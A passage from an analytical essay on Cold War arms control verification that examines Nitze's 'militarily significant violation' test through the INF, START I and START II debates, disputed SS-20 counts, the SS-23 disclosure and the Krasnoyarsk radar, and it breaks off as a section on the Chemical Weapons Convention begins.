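Nitze explained his criterion at the National Press Club on 15 December 1987. The text is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that treaties exist to limit an adversary's military capabilities, and that verification is there to make sure they do. The United States wanted to know that the other side "has not moved beyond the intended limits in any militarily significant way", and to detect any such violation in time to respond. He said this was what Reagan meant by effective verification.

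On 28 January 1988 he gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the fuller version that people usually quote. The United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively "and thereby deny the other side the benefit of ...". (Secretary of State James Baker later restated the test for START.)

The criterion applies only if a party exceeds the treaty's limits. It doesn't cover a military advantage that a state gains by building something the treaty doesn't mention.

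The violation must also be militarily significant, which excludes small breaches. This restates Harold Brown's position of 1979. Nitze gave no numerical threshold for military significance and no method for setting one.

Detection "in time" is relative to the response, as in the timing sum for hidden missile production.

The last clause is more modest than it sounds. Denying a violator its benefit only restores the injured side's position, which Iklé thought a poor deterrent. Nitze nonetheless said that the ability to detect and respond would deter violations. For this to be true, cheating has to cost something even when nobody notices it. Suppose that hiding missiles costs K whether or not the other side finds them. With G, p and r as before (the gain, the chance of detection and the chance that a response follows), the cheat can expect:

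**(1 − pr)G − K**

Cheating then loses on average if pr is greater than 1 − K/G. If hiding the missiles costs a fifth of what they are worth, pr has to exceed 0.8. If the missiles are worth only half as much, because nobody has tested them or practised with them, pr has to exceed only 0.6. Nitze's case for INF relied mostly on how quickly hidden missiles would lose their value, and less on the chance of finding them.

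### Why hidden missiles would decay

Nitze told the Press Club that the Soviet Union might succeed in hiding missiles, but that it could not test them, train troops to use them or keep up their support bases without the United States detecting it. Without testing, training and bases, he argued, there would be no militarily significant force. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reports that he told the Senate Moscow could maintain such a force "only at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability".

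Other witnesses agreed. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, said that a hidden cache would quickly lose its military effectiveness because the Soviets could not test it. His predecessor, Caspar Weinberger, said he didn't know whether the Soviets had extra missiles, but that any they hid would soon become unreliable. William Colby, the former CIA director, told the senators that the Soviets could hide one weapon or several, but said, "It is not possible to hide an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

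The decay argument also addresses an objection that critics could have drawn from Nitze's own complaint about SALT II, that limits mean little if violations do not matter. They could have asked why 300 hidden SS-20s were tolerable when NATO had spent eight years trying to get rid of about 440 deployed ones. Nitze's answer was that a hidden missile with no trained crew and no recent test is worth much less than one deployed with a regiment. That seems right, but it does not establish how much less the hidden missile is worth or how quickly it loses its value.

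Nitze gave no rate of decay, and the rate matters a great deal. Take a hidden force of 300 missiles, of which 90 per cent would work at first. If the number that would work falls by a tenth each year, there are 270 usable missiles at the start, 159 after five years and 94 after ten. Should 100 working missiles count as significant, the force stays significant for more than nine years. If the number halves each year instead, the force drops below 100 in about a year and a half. (These rates are invented. The real ones depend on solid fuel, electronics and how well the owner looks after them.)

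A secret force usually grows until it matters, but decay also means that a hidden reserve of old missiles is strongest on the first day, so there is no warning period. The INF Treaty's schedule reduced this problem because the Soviet Union could legally hold SS-20s for up to three years while it destroyed them, and a hidden reserve added little during that time. After the third year, the treaty's safety depended on how far the reserve had already declined.

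Another weakness was that the SS-25, a legal intercontinental missile, could provide cover for hidden SS-20s. It also travelled on vehicles, and its first stage was very similar to the SS-20's. By training on the SS-25, crews might keep up the skills needed for the SS-20 while officially having nothing to do with it. Peter Samuel of the *New York City Tribune*, whose reports are in the CIA file, wrote that the Soviets had converted two SS-20 bases to SS-25s and that 36 SS-20s had disappeared from them. The treaty dealt with part of the problem by letting the United States inspect SS-25 bases by satellite. Six times a year for the first three years, it could require the Soviets to bring every missile and launcher at a base out of its garage to be seen.

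A hidden missile could also have had a warhead. Each side could remove the warheads and guidance systems from its missiles before destroying them, so the Soviet Union would legally have plenty of both.

Jesse Helms, the Republican senator who led the opposition, pointed out that the Soviets could aim SS-25s at the targets in Europe that SS-20s had covered. Joseph Biden and other senators called this a red herring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say*. The point was better than they allowed, but it did not help Helms's case, because Moscow had less to gain from hiding an illegal missile if it could cover the same targets with a legal one. No ratified treaty then limited the number of SS-25s. Nitze replied that using expensive long-range missiles for this purpose would generally be a waste. That is true, so a cheaper hidden missile would still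 have had some value, but not much.

*Verification Technologies* (1990), a study of the coming START treaty by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), makes the general point that one should judge the advantage of cheating against what a state could do legally. Critics of INF complained mainly that the Soviets might hide SS-20s and that they did not need SS-20s. By OTA's measure these complaints conflict, because hiding missiles the Soviets did not need would give them little advantage.

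The decay argument works only because INF was a ban. If a treaty permits some missiles, their owner may keep testing them, training crews and running bases, all of which can benefit a hidden reserve. A ban also makes evidence easier to interpret. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, explains that under INF "one such missile was too many". Under a limit of 100, an inspector who sees a missile still has to work out whether it is one of the 100 permitted.

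### Why not inspect anywhere, at any time?

The INF Treaty gave inspectors more access than any earlier arms control treaty. Each side listed its missiles and the sites where it kept them. The Soviet list had 128 sites and the American list had 30. Inspectors visited the sites to check the numbers, watched the missiles being cut up or burned, and returned to confirm that nothing was left. For 13 years they could also make a limited number of visits at short notice. After a team landed and named a listed site, the host had nine hours to take the team there.

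The treaty let thirty American inspectors live outside the gates of a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviets had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. Sensors would weigh and measure departing vehicles, and imaging equipment would examine the inside of anything big enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet negotiators first offered to let inspectors look inside every thirtieth missile canister, but the two sides settled on eight such inspections a year.

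The inspections all took place at sites that the Soviet Union had declared. In January 1988 a critic asked what good it did to inspect agreed sites carefully when Moscow might be violating the treaty somewhere else. Nitze accepted the premise and said that only inspections "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal, would offer even a hope of guaranteeing that there were no hidden missiles. He rejected such inspections because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States.

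The administration took some time to reach this view. According to Michael Gordon in the *New York Times*, it originally wanted to send inspectors almost anywhere in the Soviet Union that might hold a banned missile, and civilian officials in the Pentagon promoted the idea. American intelligence experts, military officers and weapons developers then objected to letting Soviet inspectors search the United States as freely. In the summer of 1987, after Moscow had agreed to eliminate the missiles rather than limit them, Washington reduced its demands, explaining that a ban would be easier to verify.

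Late that autumn the idea came back as what negotiators called the "Froot Loops plan". Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff took it to Geneva less than a month before the summit. Each side would keep a secret list of places closed to inspection. The United States could therefore refuse a Soviet request to see a highly sensitive plant, but it would arrange a visit to an innocent one, such as a breakfast cereal factory. Some American delegates wondered what would happen if the Soviets put too many places on their list. The Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov dismissed the plan, and the Americans dropped it.

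Even unlimited access probably would not have found many missiles. Suppose there are 10,000 Soviet buildings large enough to hold an SS-20 and 10 of them contain one. Twenty visits a year to buildings chosen at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding anything, so inspectors need to know where to go. PSR's *An Assessment of the Utility of On Site Inspection for INF*, a contractor's study from the Soviet period, reaches a similar conclusion. It treats inspection as a supplement to satellites and other national technical means that can resolve ambiguities they reveal. A right to go anywhere would have been more useful after a tip, and that might have worried a cheat. The US government judged this benefit less important than keeping its own laboratories secret.

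NIPP (2020), a defence policy institute, published the view of a former Senate intelligence staff member who had worked on INF under Reagan. He thought the treaty's central limits were well matched to what American verification could do. That is fair for deployed missiles and declared sites, but harder to defend for stored missiles, as the dispute over Soviet missile numbers shows.

### How many SS-20s?

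The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s. Helms told the Senate that this number was false. He said that classified figures from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) indicated up to 300 more, and that Moscow was therefore already violating a treaty that had not yet come into force. He asked why the DIA kept to its estimate while the State Department and the CIA accepted the Soviet number, and suggested that somebody had been falsifying the figures.

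The competing estimates became public in early 1988 through leaks and Helms's memoranda. Most of the detail comes from Samuel's reports, which relied on unnamed officials, so the figures are less reliable than the declaration they challenge. The estimates are easier to understand when compared with the number of missiles deployed on launchers, which the administration put at 441.

| Source of the figure | SS-20s | Missiles per launcher | Difference from 650 |
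|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550 to 600 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 50 to 100 fewer |
| Soviet declaration | 650 | 1.5 | none |
| CIA and State Department, revised | 700 | 1.6 | 50 more |
| One reload for every launcher | 882 | 2.0 | 232 more |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate | 950 | 2.2 | 300 more |
| DIA | 1,000 to 1,200 | 2.3 to 2.7 | 350 to 550 more |
| Highest estimate by some analysts | 2,250 | 5.1 | 1,600 more |

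The agencies agreed fairly well on the number of launchers, which satellites could see, but disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets had for each one. The Pentagon had said for years that the Soviets built the SS-20 to be reloaded. One reload per launcher would mean 882 missiles, not counting any kept for tests or as replacements. The figure of 2,250 assumes about five missiles per launcher. Helms's memorandum called it a derived number, and the term also fits most of the other figures in the table.

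According to Samuel's sources, Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral William Crowe, met the DIA's director, Leonard Perroots, in late January and asked him to lower his estimate. Perroots reportedly refused, saying that no new intelligence cast doubt on it. One official claimed that his superiors had warned him he might endanger ratification. Such pressure would be a bad way to settle an intelligence dispute, but it wouldn't show that the DIA's multiplier was correct.

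The strongest evidence for the Soviet figure is that it was higher than the CIA and the State Department had expected. A government trying to hide missiles could have declared 600 and matched their estimates. Moscow declared at least 50 more than that, which considerably embarrassed both agencies. It may not have known what they believed, or it may have been guarding against the DIA's higher estimates. Nitze told the senators only that the Soviet data were "on the whole, within the bounds of our intelligence estimates". Those estimates ran from 550 to more than 1,000, so almost any plausible declaration would have fallen within them.

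Samuel also reported an intelligence assessment that the United States had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting an illegally deployed SS-20, and noted that a satellite intended for finding mobile missiles was still on the ground after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The chance of detecting a violation would depend on how the missiles were stored. If they were in ten separate places, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 89 per cent. If they were all in one depot, it would be 20 per cent, or perhaps less, because a stored missile gives fewer signs than a deployed one. However, a single defector or lucky photograph could then reveal the whole reserve.

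When the hearings opened, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had not yet delivered the report on verifiability that the 1977 law required. General William Burns, nominated to head the agency, agreed that a report was needed and said that work was under way. Helms asked the committee to keep its hearings open until the report arrived.

The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988. The Soviet Union then destroyed 654 SS-20s, and no hidden force of them has come to public attention since, even after the Soviet state collapsed and many of its secrets came out. The DIA's estimate was probably too high, because 300 hidden missiles would have needed guards, depots and paperwork, and somebody would probably have talked in three decades. Katz would say that the lack of a discovery proves nothing.

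### A response that took four years

Nitze said much less about how the United States would respond to hidden missiles. His Press Club speech did not describe a response, perhaps because none would be needed if hidden missiles could never become significant. He did mention that NATO would keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, some able to reach deep into the Soviet Union. With those weapons, the alliance would not have been defenceless against a hidden SS-20 force.

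Matching the missiles with similar ones would have been slow. NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles in answer to the SS-20, and the first arrived at the end of 1983. Negotiations and public protest caused some of that delay, but any later deployment would have faced them too. The United States could leave the treaty on six months' notice, but by 1991 it had destroyed the missiles it would have wanted to send back, and it would have needed new launchers as well.

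A response that takes four years cannot meet the timing condition against a reserve that is significant on the first day. Sea-launched or air-launched cruise missiles might have been a quicker response, since INF did not restrict them, and a critic in the CIA file recommended them. The critic also complained that the administration had no programme to enforce compliance. Weinberger, who supported the treaty, agreed with Helms that the United States should have specific plans for responding to Soviet cheating. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, considers the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes in general.

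The INF Treaty passed Nitze's test in 1988 only if one accepted his claim about decay. That conclusion depended little on the test's detection and response clauses.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that its army had SS-23s, a Soviet missile with a range of about 500 kilometres. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate the SS-23 within 18 months of the treaty's entry into force, and that deadline had passed about three months earlier. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have the missiles too. Each of the three countries had roughly two dozen, for a total of a little over 70.

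None of them had appeared in the Soviet declaration. Moscow said it had transferred the missiles to its allies, with conventional warheads, before it signed the treaty, so they were no longer Soviet. The legal argument had some basis, since INF covered American and Soviet missiles and did not explicitly mention West Germany's Pershing IAs. But the negotiators had all known about the West German missiles, and the United States agreed to withdraw the nuclear warheads it held for them, while it had not known to ask about the SS-23s.

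The administration of George H. W. Bush concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. It was harder to say whether the Soviet Union had also broken the treaty, because that depended on when ownership of the missiles had really passed and whether Moscow had kept nuclear warheads available for missiles it no longer claimed to own.

The criterion's first condition, a move beyond the treaty's limits, was therefore in dispute. The second, that the move be militarily significant, was almost certainly not met. The 70 or so missiles were about 4 per cent of the 1,836 that the Soviet Union had declared, and by March 1990 the Warsaw Pact was falling apart. It is difficult to think of a military decision that NATO would have made differently. Nitze's test requires timely detection only of significant violations, so it did not apply here, and the United States neither passed nor failed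 it.

The discovery was much harder to reconcile with Nitze's argument that INF met his standard. He had said that the United States would detect the crews and bases that a useful force needs. The SS-23s had both. They belonged to three regular armies that could maintain them and train with them. Those armies also had Scud missiles, which INF permitted, so the presence of missile troops had an ordinary explanation. The SS-23 units went unrecorded under the treaty for 27 months after the signing, and the United States learned about them from one of the countries that owned them.

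The missiles were also in a region that Western intelligence watched closely. American inspectors had the right to visit Soviet INF sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but not the local armies' own depots. Ifft lists other secrets that came out in similar ways. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and deaths among people living nearby exposed illegal Soviet anthrax production. If monitors missed 70 missiles in central Europe, an official who had counted on finding a similar number in Siberia should have become less confident.

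## START I and START II: officials asked to put a number on significance

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, on 31 July 1991 after nine years of negotiation. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Unlike the INF Treaty, it let both countries continue testing missiles and training crews, so a hidden missile would have kept its military value for longer. The Soviet Union broke up before the Senate voted, and in May 1992 Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine jointly took over its obligations under the treaty.

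According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995), Secretary of State James Baker told the Senate in January 1992 that a key criterion for a treaty's verifiability was whether the United States could spot a militarily significant breach of the limits "before it became a threat to national security".

Nitze had required detection early enough for an effective response. Baker's wording, taken literally, permits later detection. In the earlier example, a state secretly builds 5 missiles a month, and 100 are significant. Analysts who find the plant in month 19 meet Baker's deadline by a month. But if their government then needs 4 months to decide and 12 to field a countermeasure, it will not be in place until month 35, when the state has 175 extra missiles. Baker probably did not mean to change the test. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*,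 treats his words as repeating Nitze's definition, and the Congressional Research Service also describes the American standard as detection in time to respond and offset the threat.

### Small breaches that form a pattern

Baker added one requirement to Nitze's, that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security", as quoted by Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on START for the Foreign Relations Committee.

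The addition addresses the Heritage Foundation's 1978 complaint about incremental violations. Under Nitze's wording, a monitoring system could miss every small breach and still pass, as long as it caught the large ones. Baker's wording also requires officials to examine breaches below the threshold of significance and compare each breach with the others.

That requirement demands a lot of the sensors, because a pattern is harder to detect than a single event. If a state commits ten small breaches and the other side has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each, the chance of noticing at least one is 89 per cent. But three is perhaps the fewest that anyone would call a pattern, and the chance of noticing at least three is only 32 per cent. With twenty breaches, it rises to 79 per cent. The requirement is therefore much more useful against a long campaign of cheating than a short one.

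Several breaches may also have no military significance when taken together. In March 1993 the executive branch sent Congress a report, summarised by Hafemeister, listing six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty. The Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers instead of separately, made errors in their data and relocated training launchers without notice. They had left two missiles at a base after they should have removed them, and parked some SS-20s just outside two destruction sites. For ten days in March 1990 they also refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory. Hafemeister attributes most of these violations to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, which seems right. Only the refusal at Votkinsk could have helped to conceal a larger violation. Six breaches that all helped to hide or operate the same missiles would have been far more worrying,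 but Baker's clause contained no rule for distinguishing such a series from this one.

### What American intelligence could count

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) is the most careful public account of what the United States could monitor. It summarises a classified report of more than 160 pages. The senators agreed with intelligence officials that the United States could monitor most of the treaty well, but they listed some important exceptions.

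| What American intelligence had to monitor | Confidence in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Number of deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | Virtual certainty |
| Number of deployed mobile missiles | Adequate |
| Warheads attributed to each type of missile under the counting rules | High |
| Destruction or conversion of launchers and bombers | High |
| Mobile missiles in storage | Questionable |
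| Warheads actually on a given missile | Not reliable without inspection |
| Range of air-launched cruise missiles, and number on each bomber | Relatively low |

Much of this resembles SALT II, where satellites could count silos but not see inside them. But START settled the earlier dispute over telemetry, at least for missiles. With a few exemptions, each side had to broadcast its flight-test measurements unencrypted and hand over the tapes. Analysts could therefore be confident of how many warheads the Soviets had tested on a type of missile, but not of how many a particular missile carried.

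In September 1990 the Soviet Union declared that all its SS-N-18 submarine missiles, which could each carry seven warheads, carried only three. American intelligence could not tell whether this was true. Russia still had 208 of these missiles in December 1994. If each had carried seven warheads instead of three, Russia would have had 832 undeclared warheads.

START allowed ten inspections a year in which Americans could check the number of warheads on a missile. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought these would show "over time" whether the other side was adding warheads to its silo missiles. If one missile in twenty carries too many warheads, and each inspection covers one missile chosen at random, ten inspections have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile, and thirty, over three years, have a 79 per cent chance.

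The United States had accepted some of the gaps in exchange for other things it wanted. Its negotiators asked for permanent monitors at the gates of Soviet plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, which would have made it much harder to build mobile missiles in secret. The Soviets resisted, and the Americans gave way in return for concessions on the B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief U.S. negotiator, Linton Brooks, acknowledged that this left the United States less confident that the Soviets were not making extra missiles at undeclared sites.

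Sea-launched cruise missiles stayed outside the treaty, partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to protect an American lead in the technology. The Chiefs admitted that nobody had found a verifiable way to restrict these missiles. An American lead may be a good reason to tolerate weak monitoring.

### The number the Joint Chiefs would not give

Stored mobile missiles caused the most concern. Robert Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the Senate that his analysts could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for non-deployed missiles. He judged that the Soviets had not kept a programme to store "several hundred or more" undeclared strategic missiles. That judgement did not rule out a smaller stock of perhaps one or two hundred.

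Whether two hundred would matter depends on the missile. Two hundred SS-25s would carry 200 warheads. The same number of SS-24s, which came in a version that travelled by rail, would carry 2,000, or a third of everything START allowed. (Both would also need launchers, which are harder to hide than spare missiles.)

The Joint Chiefs concluded that the risk from anything the intelligence agencies might miss was low. But the Senate Intelligence Committee recorded that the Chiefs declined to say how many covertly deployed missiles would be militarily significant. They said instead that "there is little military incentive for them to resort to cheating".

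This does not answer the question, because 500 hidden missiles could have mattered even though Russia might have had little reason to hide them. The senators also pointed out that a country may violate a treaty for reasons that have little to do with rational military planning as Americans understand it. They were deeply concerned about Russia's biological weapons programme, which was perhaps still running, and took it as a sign that the Russian military could violate START too, with or without the approval of civilian leaders.

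The committee would have liked the Joint Chiefs to specify both the types and the levels of cheating that would be significant, preferably before the intelligence agencies published their list of feasible cheating schemes. The public report doesn't explain why the order mattered, but it could affect the threshold the officers choose. If they set the threshold first, analysts can report whether they would detect a violation of that size, and the answer may be no. If the officers already know that analysts could miss 200 missiles, they also know that any threshold below 200 would sink a treaty their own government has signed. Even honest officers may then find reasons to choose a higher number.

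The Chiefs may have kept quiet because a cheat could use a published figure to work out how much it could safely hide, and because no single figure would suit both the SS-25 and the SS-24. A classified table could have dealt with both problems. The analysis was also feasible. Hafemeister notes that the Foreign Relations Committee's own 1992 report on START used a model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how many weapons would survive with and without violations.

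The Senate approved START on 1 October 1992 without a threshold for a militarily significant violation. Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 533* (1992) records 93 votes in favour and 6 against.

### "Many hundreds" of warheads

START II, which Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. It never came into force. William Perry, the defence secretary, gave a rough threshold for significance at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on the treaty on 1 March 1995. He said a violation could be militarily significant only if it gave Russia a number of extra warheads "certainly measured in the many hundreds".

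One way to test Perry's view is to ask how extra Russian warheads would affect America's ability to retaliate. The committee estimated that a surprise attack would leave the United States with 10 per cent of its 500 silo warheads, 65 per cent of its 1,680 submarine warheads and 30 per cent of its 1,260 bomber weapons, a total of 50 + 1,092 + 378 = 1,520. With several hundred more warheads, Russia might destroy the remaining 50 in the silos and perhaps more of the bombers, but it could not hit submarines at sea without knowing where they were.

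The American decision to take bombers off daily alert made more difference than this. The estimate assumed that some bombers were on alert, but the committee noted that none had been since September 1991. If an attack without warning destroyed them all, the total would fall by 378. Perry's threshold therefore looks cautious to anyone concerned only with retaliation. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that cheating would at best enlarge Russia's reserve.

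The threshold is different if what matters is which side would have more warheads after an attack. Shalikashvili argued that Russia would have to use so many warheads on American silos that it would end up at a disadvantage. The committee expected the United States to have about 3,440 warheads under START II and Russia 3,261. If Russia fired two at each of the 500 silos and destroyed 450 missiles, it would have 2,261 warheads left against 2,990. It would then need 729 hidden warheads to match the American total, which fits "many hundreds" well. But if Russian missiles were accurate enough to do the same damage with one warhead per silo, 229 would be enough. So this threshold depends on an estimate of Russian accuracy and a judgement about what the forces are for.

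### Warheads or delivery vehicles

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee preferred a lower threshold than Perry's but did not say what it was. It was also more concerned about extra delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) than extra warheads. This made some sense because neither START nor START II required anyone to dismantle the warheads that came off missiles, so Russia would have plenty in storage, and missiles to carry them would be scarcer.

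Some possible violations look much worse by one measure than by the other. The committee expected Russia to keep about 1,115 delivery vehicles under START II.

| Possible violation | Extra warheads | Share of 3,500 | Extra vehicles | Share of 1,115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring six warheads to each of 105 SS-19s | 525 | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| Putting ten-warhead SS-18s back in 90 converted silos | 810 | 23% | 0 | 0% |
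| Hiding 300 single-warhead SS-25s with launchers | 300 | 9% | 300 | 27% |

The committee called the SS-19s one of the treaty's most obvious opportunities for breakout. To save money, the negotiators had let the parties keep the platforms that hold a missile's warheads, so Russia could quickly reload 105 missiles with warheads. Counting delivery vehicles would not reveal this violation. Counting warheads would make 300 hidden SS-25s seem fairly minor, although they would be mobile and hard to destroy. A workable threshold would need a separate number for each kind of violation, as the Intelligence Committee had wanted in 1992.

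The Foreign Relations Committee's argument has a more serious problem. The committee rejected Perry's threshold as too high, but found that the United States could detect in good time "a violation of the magnitude contemplated by Secretary Perry". It made no such finding about the smaller violations it considered significant, saying only that some would be difficult to detect.

The committee also wrote that "all violations, intentional or otherwise, are significant". If that means militarily significant, Nitze's test would require timely detection of every breach, and no treaty, including START II, could pass. Yet the committee endorsed the treaty by 18 votes to 0. A few lines later it defined a militarily significant violation more narrowly, as one that upsets the strategic balance and requires the United States to adjust its forces. The broad statement is easier to defend as a political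 point, that a government should raise every breach with the other side, even one that changes nothing militarily. Baker's clause on marginal violations already gives a government a reason to look for such breaches.

The committee's judgment about the response was better supported. It judged that the United States could cope for a time even with a breakout of 2,500 warheads, by loading more warheads on its submarine missiles and returning B-1B bombers to nuclear duty. The 336 Trident missiles were to carry five warheads each but could carry eight, which would add 1,008. The 96 B-1Bs could carry 2,304 weapons. These forces already existed, so the response would not have to wait for new production.

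The prepared response would also help if officials had set the threshold too high, because the United States could still offset a violation it had wrongly dismissed. But the response depended on a stockpile of about 8,500 warheads. These warheads need tritium, a gas that decays by half every 12.3 years, and the United States had stopped making it. The committee thought that tritium from retired warheads would last perhaps another fifteen years, and that restarting production would probably take about as long.

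### What changes when forces shrink

The committee argued that even minor violations pose a proportionately greater risk when each side has fewer weapons. By the same arithmetic as in the SALT debate, three hundred hidden warheads are 5 per cent of START's 6,000 but 9 per cent of START II's 3,500.

But a share of the total is only a rough guide to danger, because the vulnerability of the remaining weapons also matters. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee estimated that the share of American warheads that would survive a surprise attack would rise from 37 per cent before START to 44 per cent under START II. Single-warhead missiles also make poor targets. But the number of surviving warheads would fall from about 4,090 to 1,520. Each hidden Russian warhead would therefore threaten a smaller but less vulnerable force. The net effect depends on whether 1,520 warheads are enough to deter Russia,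 and the committee thought they were.

START II would also have changed what monitors had to look for. Once its ban on multiple-warhead land missiles took effect, a single sighting of a rail-mobile SS-24 anywhere other than a space-launch site would have been clear evidence of a violation. But the ban would also have pushed Russia towards the road-mobile SS-25, whose numbers the committee expected to grow from 354 to perhaps 700. American intelligence was least accurate at counting mobile missiles.

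### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

People can agree that a state has broken a treaty and still disagree about whether the breach matters. The best-known example is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, and required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. A radar further inland can also help to track incoming warheads and direct interceptors at them, which is called battle management.

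The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across about 2,250 miles of Soviet territory. Dewey reports that it went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for it. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a 1980s press report in the CIA's files, described a complex 479 feet long that experts believed could help defend Soviet missile fields. Washington rejected Moscow's explanations. A Soviet internal paper, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, complained in turn about a large new American radar at Thule in Greenland.

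In his 1987 Heritage Foundation paper, Dewey gave the radar as a leading example of "militarily significant" Soviet violations. Hafemeister calls the radar a clear-cut violation but says it was not militarily significant as an aid to shooting down American missiles.

Hafemeister is right about the radar itself. It could not destroy a warhead, and the Soviet Union would also have needed a great many interceptors to defend missile fields against a large attack. Dewey gives no estimate of how many American warheads such a defence might have stopped. He was thinking partly of other Soviet projects, including new interceptor missiles and a laser whose purpose American analysts disputed. He argued that such uncertainties together add to the military risk.

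A better argument on Dewey's side concerns time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a national missile defence needs radars that take six years to build and interceptors that take two, and that the other side would need four years to respond. If a state starts building the radars only when it breaks out of the treaty, its rivals see them going up and have six years, which is enough. If it has already built the radars, they have only two years. An illegal radar can therefore add almost nothing to a state's present strength but still shorten the time its next violation would take to become significant. How far this applied to Krasnoyarsk depends on how many more radars the Soviets would have needed and how close they were to having the interceptors.

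The outcome mostly supports Hafemeister. The United States found the radar long before any nationwide defence existed, and he mentions a plan to turn the site into a furniture factory. American diplomacy succeeded slowly, though, since the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) dates the case from 1983 to 1993. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* lists a working early-warning radar at Yeniseysk, in the same part of Siberia. This makes it somewhat more likely that the Soviets wanted the original radar mainly for warning, though it would have violated the treaty either way.

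The Senate tried to get an official answer to questions like this one when it approved START. It required the President to report within 180 days on Soviet violations and Soviet compliance under five arms control agreements, and to compare their military significance. Hafemeister, who had helped to prepare the requirement, found that the March 1993 report had 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison. Its overall judgement on INF was one sentence, which said that the treaty had on balance strengthened Western security. The executive branch also dropped the phrase "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the title. Hafemeister was hardly neutral, since he had wanted the report to be done properly, but the page counts support his criticism.

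### Confidence in Russia

Pell, a senior Democratic senator, recalled in 1995 that the Foreign Relations Committee had approved SALT II by 9 votes to 6. It approved START II by 18 to 0. Between the two votes, the government in Moscow had changed more than the means of verification. Inspection and telemetry had improved a good deal, but analysts still could not count stored missiles well or see how many warheads a missile carried.

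The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that a major reason for the administration's confidence in 1992 was its view that Russia had neither the ability nor the motive to cheat. The committee largely agreed. It wrote that the limits of American monitoring and the plausible ways to cheat would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united, aggressive and militarily effective.

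Nitze's test is whether the United States would detect a significant violation in time if the other side committed one. The administration answered partly that Russia would not commit one. A lower chance of violation reduces the overall risk but does not improve the monitoring. Suppose the United States has a 50 per cent chance of missing a hidden force. If there is a 20 per cent chance that Russia will try to build one, the risk of an undetected force is 10 per cent. If the chance of an attempt falls to 2 per cent, the risk falls to 1 per cent. The risk would rise again if relations worsened, even with no change to the treaty.

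A government can reasonably consider the other side's intentions when deciding whether to sign a treaty. The "adequate" standard of the 1970s openly allowed this. In 1992 officials called START "effectively verifiable", but their reasoning was close to the older standard.

Some of the changes in Russia did make violations easier to detect. Journalists and legislators had begun to question the military, and supply chains for missiles now crossed the borders of independent states, so a secret programme would have involved more people who might talk. Perry told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had visited a missile test range and an operational site, and had discussed the programmes with Russian scientists and officers. Such access provides real evidence, but unlike inspections, it is not a treaty obligation, so a later government can withdraw it at will.

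The committee considered the provisions for monitoring mobile missiles adequate "provided Russia continues along the path to greater openness", and warned that otherwise both START treaties might no longer be verifiable. By December 1995 it already had doubts, citing the war in Chechnya, Russia's biological weapons programme and its failure to meet deadlines for reducing conventional forces. It wanted the United States to keep sources of information that did not depend on Russian cooperation. But Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, had told the senators in February 1995 that the intelligence agencies were putting fewer resources into studying the Russian military, and that they had steadily lost trained analysts of its strategic forces since 1993.

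## Chemical weapons and nuclear material: thresholds set in tonnes and kilograms

In 1992 the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not say how many hidden missiles would be significant under START, but in 1997 the Senate debated a resolution that specified one metric ton as a significant amount of chemical agent.

The resolution concerned the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 130 countries signed in January 1993. The convention bans the development, production, storage and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Members declare their stocks and relevant chemical plants to the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit the declared sites. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of an undeclared site it finds suspicious, though the host may limit what the inspectors see.

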